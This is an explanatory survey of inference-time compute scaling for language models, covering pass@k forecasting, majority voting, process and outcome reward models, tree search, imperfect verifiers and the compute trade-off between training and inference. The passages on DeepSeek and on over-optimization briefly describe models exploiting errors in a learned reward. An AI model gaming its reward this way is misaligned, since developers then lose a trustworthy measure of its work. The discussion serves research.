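Developers want to estimate pass@k for thousands of attempts without running them all, partly because a harmful output that is rare in testing may become common across millions of users. The usual method is to calculate pass@k for small k, fit a straight line on logarithmic axes and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails. The points all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the power law that the line represents may hold only at large k. For example, the failure rate might equal A/k^α + B/k^β, with A much larger than B and α larger than β. The first term dominates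 at small k and the second at large k, so a line fitted at small k gives the wrong exponent for large k.

Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit it to the number of successes on each problem and calculate pass@k from the result. They also make more attempts at the hardest problems, because problems with p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 are both almost certain to be solved within a few dozen attempts. With 10,000 samples in total, their forecasts were much closer than those of earlier methods to a reference calculated from 10,000 samples per problem.

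Such a forecast still depends on the assumed distribution. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that n attempts per problem determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, however many problems the test has. For k above n, pass@k also depends on higher powers. For example, a 50% score with one attempt per problem is consistent with a pass@10 of 99.9%, if every problem has p = 0.5, or of 50%, if half the problems are always solved and half never are. A second attempt at each problem would distinguish these cases, whereas testing more problems once each would not.

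The newest method, in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), forecasts the effect of both longer attempts and more attempts. It predicts the chance of a correct answer at budgets from 128 to 4,096 tokens, then uses ten samples per training question to estimate how much actual success rates vary around that prediction. Ignoring this variation can make average pass@k look too high, as in the SuperGPQA example.

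### Voting on the answer

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to choose an answer without tests when questions have a short final answer. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues expected different correct lines of reasoning to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones.

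With 40 chains per question instead of a single chain from greedy decoding, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy rose from 17.1% to 27.7% for LaMDA-137B, and from 4.1% to 7.3% for UL2-20B. The gains were smaller on tests of common sense. On StrategyQA, for example, PaLM improved from 75.3% to 81.6%.

Voting makes the model's most common answer even more likely to be chosen, whether that answer is right or wrong. The table shows two questions, each with two possible answers. The model answers correctly 60% of the time on one question and 40% on the other.

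| Samples | Vote correct, 60% question | Vote correct, 40% question | pass@k, 40% question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 92% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | almost 100% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | almost 100% |

Drawing more samples on the 40% question makes them more likely to include the correct answer, but also makes the majority vote more likely to select a wrong one. With more samples, voting accuracy on a test approaches the share of questions for which the correct answer is the most common, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* calls the modal ceiling. Voting therefore helps overall only if that share is higher than the accuracy of a single sample.

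The correct answer can win with less than half the votes. If 30% of samples are expected to give the correct answer and 20% the most common wrong answer, the correct answer's expected lead grows by one vote every ten samples and reaches twice its standard deviation after about 200 samples. With shares of 45% and 15%, it reaches that point after about 23 samples.

In Brown and colleagues' MATH experiment, voting and two rules that used a learned scorer all levelled off at around 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra samples mostly added rare correct answers to hard problems, too few among thousands of samples to change a vote. Voting also requires answers that match exactly, so it can't be used for essays. Some later systems have a model read the samples and write a merged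 answer.

### Fewer votes and selected votes

Many votes are settled before all the samples have been drawn. As Hariri and colleagues describe them, Early-Stopping Self-Consistency stops after a run of identical answers, and Adaptive-Consistency stops once the probability that the leading answer is really more common than the runner-up reaches a threshold. With two possible answers, and every split between them equally likely beforehand, that probability is 97% after a 4–0 start and 89% after a 4–1 start, so a 95% threshold would stop sampling only in the first case. Stopping early saves tokens but doesn't make the vote more accurate, because a wrong answer can also gain a large enough lead to end the sampling.

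The model's own probabilities are a poor basis for weighting the votes. Wang and colleagues weighted each PaLM chain by its length-adjusted probability and scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the unweighted vote. The adjusted probabilities were nearly the same for every chain. Without the length adjustment, accuracy fell to 59.9%.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had more success by discarding chains. Its method, DeepConf, measures confidence at each token by how concentrated the model's probabilities are, so confidence is high when nearly all the probability is on one token. DeepConf scores a chain by one part of it, such as the last 2,048 tokens or the least confident stretch of that length, because an average over the whole chain can hide a brief drop in confidence. The results below are for problems from two mathematics contests, with 512 chains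 per problem. The last column shows the results of keeping only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings and weighting their votes by confidence.

| Model | Contest | One chain | Plain vote | Weighted vote, all chains | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
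| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Here too, weighting alone changed almost nothing. Discarding 90% of the chains gave DeepSeek-8B about four more correct answers on a 30-problem contest. It gave GPT-OSS-120B about one fewer on the same contest, where some of that model's most confident chains were wrong. The widely quoted score of 99.9% is less than one problem better than the plain vote.

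DeepConf can also save tokens while sampling. It completes 16 chains to set a confidence threshold, abandons any later chain that drops below it, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this method used 84.7% fewer tokens than the 512-chain vote and raised the score from 97.1% to 97.9%. It still used about 78 times as many tokens as a single chain.

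### What the samples contain and what the system returns

In August 2026, Hariri and colleagues released 1.4 million sampled attempts, which let researchers test different rules for choosing an answer on the same set of samples. In one part of the study, 20 model configurations each gave 80 answers to each of 120 competition problems. Median coverage across the configurations rose from 56.5% with one sample to 82.1% with 80. The median share of problems with all 80 answers correct was only 15.0%, so a typical model got most problems right in some attempts and wrong in others.

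Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 had the best single-sample accuracy, 75.6%. Its 80 samples included a correct answer to 91.7% of the problems, but a vote returned the correct answer to only 78.3%. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, the rule that had helped Codex, scored 65.8%, worse than a single sample. This may be because long chains of thought can contain repetitive passages that are easy to predict.

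On 186 problems from newer contests, Hariri and colleagues had a language model score each answer without access to the correct one, and returned the highest-scoring answer.

| Model and reasoning effort | Coverage with 80 samples | Correct answer returned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 72.6% | 58.1% | 14.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 91.9% | 75.8% | 16.1 |
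| gpt-oss-20b, high | 93.6% | 81.7% | 11.8 |

Going from medium to high effort added less than two points to coverage but about six to the accuracy of the returned answer. With only 186 problems, these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that longer reasoning mainly made correct answers easier to pick out on problems the model could already sometimes solve.

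## 2021 to 2024: learned verifiers and tree search

A majority vote uses only the final answer of each solution. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to read the whole solution and estimate the probability that it is correct. Best-of-n sampling with such a verifier draws n solutions and returns the one with the highest score. A verifier that can also score unfinished solutions can guide a tree search, much as value estimates did in AlphaGo Zero.

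### A verifier for word problems

The same paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. GPT-3 did badly on them. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from models of different sizes and estimated that fine-tuning alone would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had.

To build the verifier, they fine-tuned a generator on 7,500 training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model to predict these labels. They stopped fine-tuning the generator after two passes over the problems, because further training made its samples too similar, so fewer problems had a correct solution among the hundred.

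After each token, the verifier estimates the partial solution's chance of success. It learned more slowly than a verifier that predicted only at the end, but its final results were better. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the extra predictions push the model to assess the reasoning throughout instead of memorizing the right answers.

With 100 samples per problem, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, which is roughly the gain from making a model 30 times larger. But by the 2N rule, generating and checking 100 solutions with the small models takes about seven times as many operations at inference as generating one solution with the large model. The best system solved 55% of the problems, and a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%, according to OpenAI.

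Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. A larger set of samples is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. The verifier may have been prone to this error. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it relied on fairly coarse cues, because a small verifier worked well with a large generator.

### Outcome and process supervision

Cobbe's verifier is an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns from labels on whole solutions. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is still labeled correct, and the label on a wrong solution doesn't show where the mistake is. A process reward model (PRM) learns from a label on each step.

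*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared outcome-supervised reward models (ORMs) with process-supervised ones (PRMs) on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. To train the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 sampled solutions. The system drew 96 solutions per problem and took a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. It got 14.8% of the answers wrong with an ORM and 14.1% with a PRM, compared with 22.3% for an unweighted vote. Annotators found a faulty step in 4.4% of the correct-answer solutions selected by the ORM and 3.5% of those selected by the PRM, but they disagreed with one another too much for that difference to be meaningful. The ORM's predictions matched the human step labels better than they matched the outcome labels used to train it, so it had apparently learned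 to assess steps.

A much larger experiment found a clear advantage for process supervision. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected PRM800K, 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from the harder MATH dataset. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labelers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative, usually stopping at the first negative one. They mainly saw solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the latest process reward model (PRM), since these must contain a mistake the PRM had missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

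Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 problems from the MATH test set into the training set to have more to train on, and tested on the remaining 500, which became the MATH-500 benchmark. With 1,860 samples per problem, the PRM selected a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead was still growing as the number of samples increased. On 234 questions from more recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

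The PRM and the ORM had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large PRM instead of human labelers to produce both process and outcome labels for the same solutions. The models trained on process labels did better at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues explain that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a model learns much more from being told which step is wrong than from being told only that the solution is wrong. They also think this result is consistent with the earlier one on GSM8K, because in their data a small number of process labels worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

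PRM800K is still in use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains on a fifth of it and a set of outcome labels.

### Step labels without people

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labelers with sampling. They defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it, had a model complete the solution eight times, and compared the answers with the known one. If two of the eight are right, the step's "soft" label is 0.25. Its "hard" label is 1, because at least one completion succeeded.

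Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand. With four completions per step, 86% of the hard labels were correct. With more completions, the accuracy fell because at least one was more likely to recover from a wrong step or reach the answer by luck.

They then trained a PRM on hard labels and used it to choose among 256 solutions per problem. These are the results with DeepSeek-67B as the generator:

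| Way of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.2% | 45.4% |
| ORM | 92.6% | 45.3% |
| PRM | 93.3% | 47.0% |
| Vote weighted by the PRM | 92.5% | 48.1% |

The PRM's lead over the ORM is less than two points on either test, much smaller than in Lightman's experiment.

These labels require no annotators, but they require compute. Sampling eight completions from each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 completions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a later method, OmegaPRM, which reduces this number by using binary search to find the first wrong step. OmegaPRM first tests a step in the middle of the solution. If some completions from that step reach the correct answer, it looks for the error in the second half. Otherwise, it looks in the first half. A ten-step solution then requires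 about four tests, or 32 completions.

### Combining the step scores

A PRM produces a score for every step, but best-of-n needs one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are independent probabilities. Wang and colleagues took the minimum. The two rules can rank solutions differently. If one solution has four steps that each score 0.95 and another has twelve that each score 0.97, the products are 0.81 and 0.69, so the shorter solution ranks higher by product and the longer one by minimum. The choice made little difference in Lightman's experiment, where the product gave 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%.

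Multiplying the step scores or taking their minimum doesn't make sense when the labels come from sampling completions. Each score then estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, which rises as a correct solution progresses. A flawless solution to a hard problem might score 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which multiply to only 0.09. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that the last step's score works best for PRMs trained this way, and that the product or minimum works best for PRMs trained on judgements of the steps themselves.

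### What the Qwen team found

Zhang and colleagues, who develop Alibaba's Qwen models, had built a PRM using sampled completions and were disappointed with it. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from several sources and tested each version in two ways. In the first test, the PRM chose among eight solutions, and its score was its average accuracy over seven benchmarks. In the second, ProcessBench, the PRM had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none. Its score was the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions.

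| Source of the labels | Training solutions | Best of 8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders, and none of the three PRMs beat the 66.2% scored by a majority vote among the same eight solutions. This is because best-of-8 checks only the final answer. The generator often reached a correct answer through faulty steps, and a PRM that correctly rejects such a solution loses a point. On ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer but a faulty step, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for one trained on PRM800K. Several publicly available PRMs had in effect become ORMs. In more than 40% of solutions, they gave their lowest score to the last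 step, which usually contains the answer.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution for training only if the sampled completions and a language model agreed on where the error was, which discarded about 60% of the data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. Its best-of-8 accuracy was 67.6%, finally higher than that of majority voting.

The 72-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) scored 69.3% on best-of-8, and an outcome reward model (ORM) of the same size scored 68.9%. On ProcessBench, the PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM 38.9. Good step labels therefore made a model much better at locating errors but barely better at choosing among eight finished solutions.

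### Verifiers that write out their judgement

The verifiers described so far score a step as soon as they have read it. A generative verifier first writes out its reasoning about the step, which lets it use more inference compute. One such verifier, GenPRM (2025), writes a rationale for each step before labelling it correct or incorrect, according to *PRO-Step* (2026). It can also write several rationales and take a vote. With voting, a 7-billion-parameter GenPRM outperformed Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM on ProcessBench.

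General-purpose models can do the same job if they reason well enough. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, which writes a long chain of thought before answering, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench without special training as a verifier, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. However, verifiers that write critiques need more compute than those that only read the solution. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the critique another 2,000, the verifier processes three times as many tokens, and it must write the critique one token at a time.

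Researchers have also found new ways to train such verifiers. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), the RL Tango method trains a generative process verifier from outcome rewards alone. *LeanPRM* trains a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language, using step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

### Beam search

Best-of-n uses the PRM only on finished solutions, whereas beam search uses it after every step. For example, the program samples 16 possible first steps, scores them and keeps the best four. It then samples four continuations of each, which makes 16 candidates again, and repeats the process until the solutions are complete. If the solutions are ten steps long, the search generates 160 steps in total, the same number as sampling 16 separate ten-step solutions.

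In principle, beam search can succeed far more often than sampling whole solutions. Suppose each of the ten steps has an independent 50% chance of being right. A single solution is then entirely correct about once in 1,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one of 16 is correct is 1.6%. Beam search with a perfect scorer fails only if all 16 candidates for some step are wrong, so it succeeds 99.98% of the time. If the scorer instead has a 10% chance at each step of filling the beam with wrong candidates, the success rate falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

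Learned scorers have often been too weak to guide search step by step. When Uesato and colleagues chose the best candidate after every step instead of at the end, the error rate rose by one to two percentage points. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that beam search beat best-of-n when the budget was small, but lost to it on easy problems when the budget was large. Some of beam search's highest-scoring solutions contained repetitive steps with no content, or had only one or two steps.

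### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) used GPT-4 both to propose steps and to score them, with no additional training. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, a first step might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The program asks GPT-4 for possible next steps, then asks it several times to rate whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It keeps the five most promising candidates at each of the three steps.

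The tree search solved 74% of 100 hard games. A single chain of thought solved 4%, and a majority vote over 100 chains solved 9%. At least one of the 100 chains was correct in 49% of the games. Sampling 100 chains cost about $0.47 per game, and the tree search cost $0.74.

The Game of 24 suits the method unusually well. A solution has only three steps, each a single equation, and it is fairly easy to see that some sets of numbers can't make 24. On small crosswords, where the search could backtrack, the method got 60% of the words right but completed only 4 of 20 puzzles.

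### Monte Carlo tree search over reasoning steps

Microsoft's rStar-Math (2025) applied the AlphaGo Zero approach to mathematical reasoning. Each move is one step of a solution, written as both text and Python code, and the program discards any step whose code fails to run. The search visits promising steps more often, as AlphaGo Zero's does, and continues each simulation to a final answer. A correct answer adds 1 to the value of every step on the path and a wrong one subtracts 1, so steps that often lead to correct answers get high values.

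These values are too noisy to serve as exact training targets, so the researchers used them only to pair better steps with worse ones from the same position. They then trained a "process preference model" to score the better step higher, and fine-tuned the generator on the best solutions. They used the two improved models for the next round of searches, as in expert iteration. Four rounds covered 747,000 problems.

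Four rounds of training on search results raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH from 58.8% to 78.4% without search at answer time. Using search to generate 64 solutions per problem raised it to 90.0%, compared with 85.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Training on search results therefore contributed more (19.6 points) than search at answer time (11.6 points). The full system also solved 8 of the 15 problems on the 2024 AIME, but 15 problems are too few for a precise comparison.

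### Why DeepSeek gave up both

In January 2025, DeepSeek published its paper on R1, a model trained to reason at length with rewards from automatic checks of its answers. The paper lists process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search among the team's unsuccessful attempts.

DeepSeek had three objections to process rewards. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Whether a step is correct is also hard to determine, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labels don't scale. And a model that trains against a learned reward eventually exploits the reward's errors, so the developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek granted that a process reward model is good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged the benefit too small for the extra compute.

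DeepSeek's tree search failed partly because text has far more possible continuations than a board game. The team limited the number of continuations each position could have, but the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a value model to guide every step, and a good one was hard to train. Without one, the team couldn't reproduce AlphaGo Zero's repeated improvement.

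rStar-Math did achieve that improvement, so DeepSeek's result doesn't show that the approach can't work. But rStar-Math was restricted to mathematics problems with known answers and steps that a computer could run. R1 avoided the question of what a step is, because its chain of thought could go back and try something else without any outside program. Some later work uses tree search mainly to produce training data. *PRO-Step*, for example, deals with systems that look up documents as they reason. Its generative PRM checks both the logic of a step and its support in the retrieved text, and guides a search whose results become training examples.

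### Formal proof

Tree search has a much better record in formal proof, where software applies exact rules to each step. In Lean, the state is a list of statements that remain to be proved. The model proposes a tactic, a command that simplifies one of them or splits it into parts, and Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the new list. When the list is empty, the proof is complete and correct. An inaccurate score can waste compute or make the search miss a proof, but it can't lead the system to return a wrong one.

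HyperTree Proof Search, a 2022 system from Meta, proved 65.4% of a held-out set of theorems in the formal language Metamath, up from 56.5% for the best earlier system. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which adapted AlphaZero's methods to Lean, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but took up to three days on some of them.

Even in formal theorem proving, generating complete proofs can compete with searching over partial ones. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) writes complete proofs, which Lean then checks. With up to 8,192 attempts per problem, it proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a standard set of competition mathematics.

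### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

Most checkers do accept some wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, examines what happens when a system keeps sampling until a verifier accepts something. If a share p of samples is correct, and the verifier accepts a share t of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

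p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

The number of samples does not appear in the formula. Suppose that 1% of samples are right and the verifier accepts all of these and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 samples, it accepts 100 correct answers and 198 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted answers are right. More samples only make it more likely that the system returns something:

| Maximum number of samples | Returns an answer | Returns a correct answer |
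|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 100 | 95% | 32% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 34% |

On an easier problem, where half the samples are right, 98% of the answers the same verifier accepts would be right too. Answers accepted after long runs of resampling are therefore less reliable than the average accepted answer, because the verifier accepts answers to easy problems early, and most of those it accepts after hundreds of attempts are for problems where p is tiny.

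Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan tested this on short programming problems, using the usual unit tests as the verifier and a more thorough set to find wrong programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more of these false positives. They concluded that no amount of resampling could raise a weak model to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

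Improving the verifier would help, but in the example f would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% before 90% of accepted answers were correct. If a second verifier had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, adding it would be enough, since f would fall to 0.04%. But two sets of tests written by the same person probably miss many of the same bugs.

Another reply is to keep sampling after the first accepted answer and compare the accepted ones. If the correct third agree and the wrong two-thirds are scattered over many answers, a vote picks the correct one. AlphaCode's clustering relied on this, but voting fails when a particular wrong answer is common.

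### Over-optimizing a learned scorer

Best-of-n with a learned scorer selects the highest-scoring answer rather than any answer above a fixed threshold, so the score needed for selection tends to rise with n. A larger n therefore favors answers whose scores are too high, which is why Cobbe and colleagues saw performance decline after 400 samples.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect with a large reward model in the role of the human judge. They trained smaller "proxy" models on its judgements, chose the best of n answers with a proxy, and had the large model score the choice. As n grew, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the true gain closely followed

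d·(α − β·d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which moves the peak to a higher n.

The formula describes preference scores, but as an illustration we can apply it to a verifier that peaks at 400 samples, like Cobbe's. The verifier would achieve 98% of its maximum gain at 100 samples and 96% at 3,200. The gain falls slowly after the peak because d grows slowly with n.

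Search over steps is much more sensitive to errors in the scorer. The quantity under the square root is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and it adds up over successive choices. Taking the best of 16 complete ten-step solutions gives a divergence of 1.8. Taking the best of 16 candidates at each of the ten steps also generates 160 steps, but it gives a divergence of 18, as much as taking the best of about 250 million complete solutions. This may explain why scorers that are good enough for ranking finished solutions have so often failed to guide a search.

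Several remedies reduce the problem. Cobbe and colleagues chose the final answer by a vote among the highest-ranked solutions, so that one solution with an inflated score couldn't decide the result. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 samples, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. A larger verifier also helps. *Math-Shepherd* reports that accuracy rose with the number of candidates when the reward model had 70 billion parameters, but fell when it had 7 billion. Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n with an imperfect scorer gets worse when n is large enough, and designed a more cautious selection rule that avoids this.

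The verifier also has to improve along with the generator. After Wang and colleagues used their PRM to train Mistral-7B further, the same PRM chose correct answers to 41.1% of MATH-500, slightly below the 42.3% of a plain vote, though combining the two gave 43.5%. Over-optimization remains a risk when a general-purpose language model is the judge. Hariri and colleagues note that earlier studies found such judges to be biased by an answer's length and the position in which it is presented, and best-of-n can select for these biases too.

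## 2024: trading training compute for inference compute

Cobbe and colleagues' small model matched a much larger one by sampling 100 answers, so it took less compute to train but more to use. A developer with a fixed total of compute therefore has to decide how much to use for training and how much for each answer.

### Curves of equal capability

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared combinations of training and inference compute that give the same performance. On a chart with logarithmic axes for training and inference compute, these combinations form a curve of equal capability. A developer can train less and use more compute per answer, or the reverse, but only within a limited range. Past one end of that range, more inference compute no longer makes up for less training, and past the other, more training no longer reduces the inference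 compute needed.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists estimates of how much each technique can trade between training and inference compute. The estimates are in orders of magnitude, so 2 means a hundredfold change.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 |
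| Pruning (removing less useful parameters) | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 |

When answers are hard to check, repeated sampling can replace a tenfold increase in training compute with a 28-fold (10^1.45) increase in inference compute. In Jones's work on Hex, the equivalent increase in inference compute was about 15-fold. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* similarly estimates that ten times the inference compute is often worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute.

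These rates determine the split between training and inference that minimizes total compute. Let T be training compute and I the inference compute for all queries together, and suppose that reducing T by β factors of ten requires increasing I by α factors of ten. Performance is then constant as long as T^α · I^β is constant, and the total T + I is smallest when T/I = α/β. If α and β are equal, training and inference should each get half. A developer using 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then switch to 10 and 10, cutting the total from 101 to 20 with no loss of performance. If α/β is 1.45, training should get 59%, so the split isn't very sensitive to the rate. If the number of queries rises, the developer should train more and use less compute per answer, but this is possible only on the sloping part of the curve.

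### Different methods for easy and hard problems

The exchange rate also depends on how hard the problem is. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems. They drew 2,048 answers to each problem, sorted the problems into five equal bins by the share of correct answers, and looked for the best way to use a given amount of inference compute in each bin.

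One option was to have the model revise its answers. Simply prompting a model to correct itself rarely helps, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. They favored wrong answers whose text resembled the correct one, to teach the model to edit instead of starting again. The model then wrote chains of up to 64 answers, with the previous four in its context each time. Accuracy improved along the chain, but the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a verifier or a vote had to choose among the answers. One long chain worked best on easy problems, while several shorter chains worked best on harder ones, probably because a new chain can try a different approach.

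The other option was to search with a process reward model. Beam search did badly on easy problems when the budget was large, but it consistently beat best-of-n in the third and fourth difficulty bins. No method made much progress in the hardest bin. Looking several steps ahead before scoring a step generally did worse than the simpler methods for the same compute.

Choosing the best strategy for each bin saved up to three-quarters of the compute. With revisions, 64 samples did better than best-of-n with 256, and with search, 16 samples nearly matched best-of-n with 64. But these figures leave out the 2,048 answers used to measure each problem's difficulty, eight times the largest search budget. Sorting by the verifier's scores doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but Snell and colleagues still calculated those scores from 2,048 samples. The fourfold saving therefore depends on finding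 a way to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

They also compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave a single greedy answer. A model M times larger, trained on the same data, needs M times the compute for both training and inference. For the same total, the small model can multiply its inference compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where R is the number of tokens generated in service divided by the number of training tokens. With M = 14, this allows about 258 answers per question at R = 0.16, 63 at R = 0.79 and 16 at R = 22. The small model generally won on easy and medium questions when R was low. The larger model won on the hardest questions, and a high R extended its lead to more of the others. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because the larger one had no additional training data and no additional samples.

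### Small models with search

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, left training costs aside and looked for the best model size at each inference budget. On GSM8K, small Pythia models with many samples did best at low budgets, until their accuracy leveled off and larger models overtook them. With C operations per question, the best number of parameters N followed

log₁₀(C) = 1.19 · log₁₀(N) + 2.03.

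By this formula, ten times the budget calls for a model seven times larger, but only about 1.4 times as many tokens.

Wu and colleagues also designed a tree search called REBASE. After each step, a process reward model scores the partial solutions, and the program divides the next continuations among them in proportion to exp(score/T), where T controls how strongly it favors high scores. If T is 0.2, two partial solutions scoring 0.9 and 0.7 get 12 and 4 of 16 continuations. Monte Carlo tree search, which spends much of its compute on estimating the value of each step, did worse than plain sampling at every budget. These are the results on MATH-500, with a weighted vote among the finished solutions:

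| Model and method | Solutions | Operations per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B, sampling | 256 | 10.0 × 10¹⁴ | 45.5% |
| Llemma-7B, REBASE | 32 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B, sampling | 64 | 12.1 × 10¹⁴ | 46.7% |
| Llemma-34B, REBASE | 32 | 7.1 × 10¹⁴ | 49.2% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that the 7-billion-parameter model needs about half as much compute as the 34-billion one for similar accuracy. A 34-billion-parameter reward model scored the solutions of both. The operation counts seem to exclude its compute, since by the 2N rule they correspond to about 280 tokens per sampled solution for either generator. Including it eliminates the twofold saving, but the small model with REBASE still needs only a little over a third as much compute as the large one with plain sampling.

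Later work found larger gains for small models, but the best strategy varied. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model can beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500 with a strategy chosen to suit the model, the reward model and the problem's difficulty. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no single strategy was always best. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a simplified mathematical model in which extra samples help more than extra training if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

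### Lifetime compute

A model's lifetime compute is its training compute plus the number of queries times the compute per query:

C = 6ND + Q · 2N · t.

Here D is the number of training tokens, Q the number of queries and t the number of tokens per query, including all attempts. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, used this sum to revise the standard advice on model size. That advice comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which modeled the training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) as

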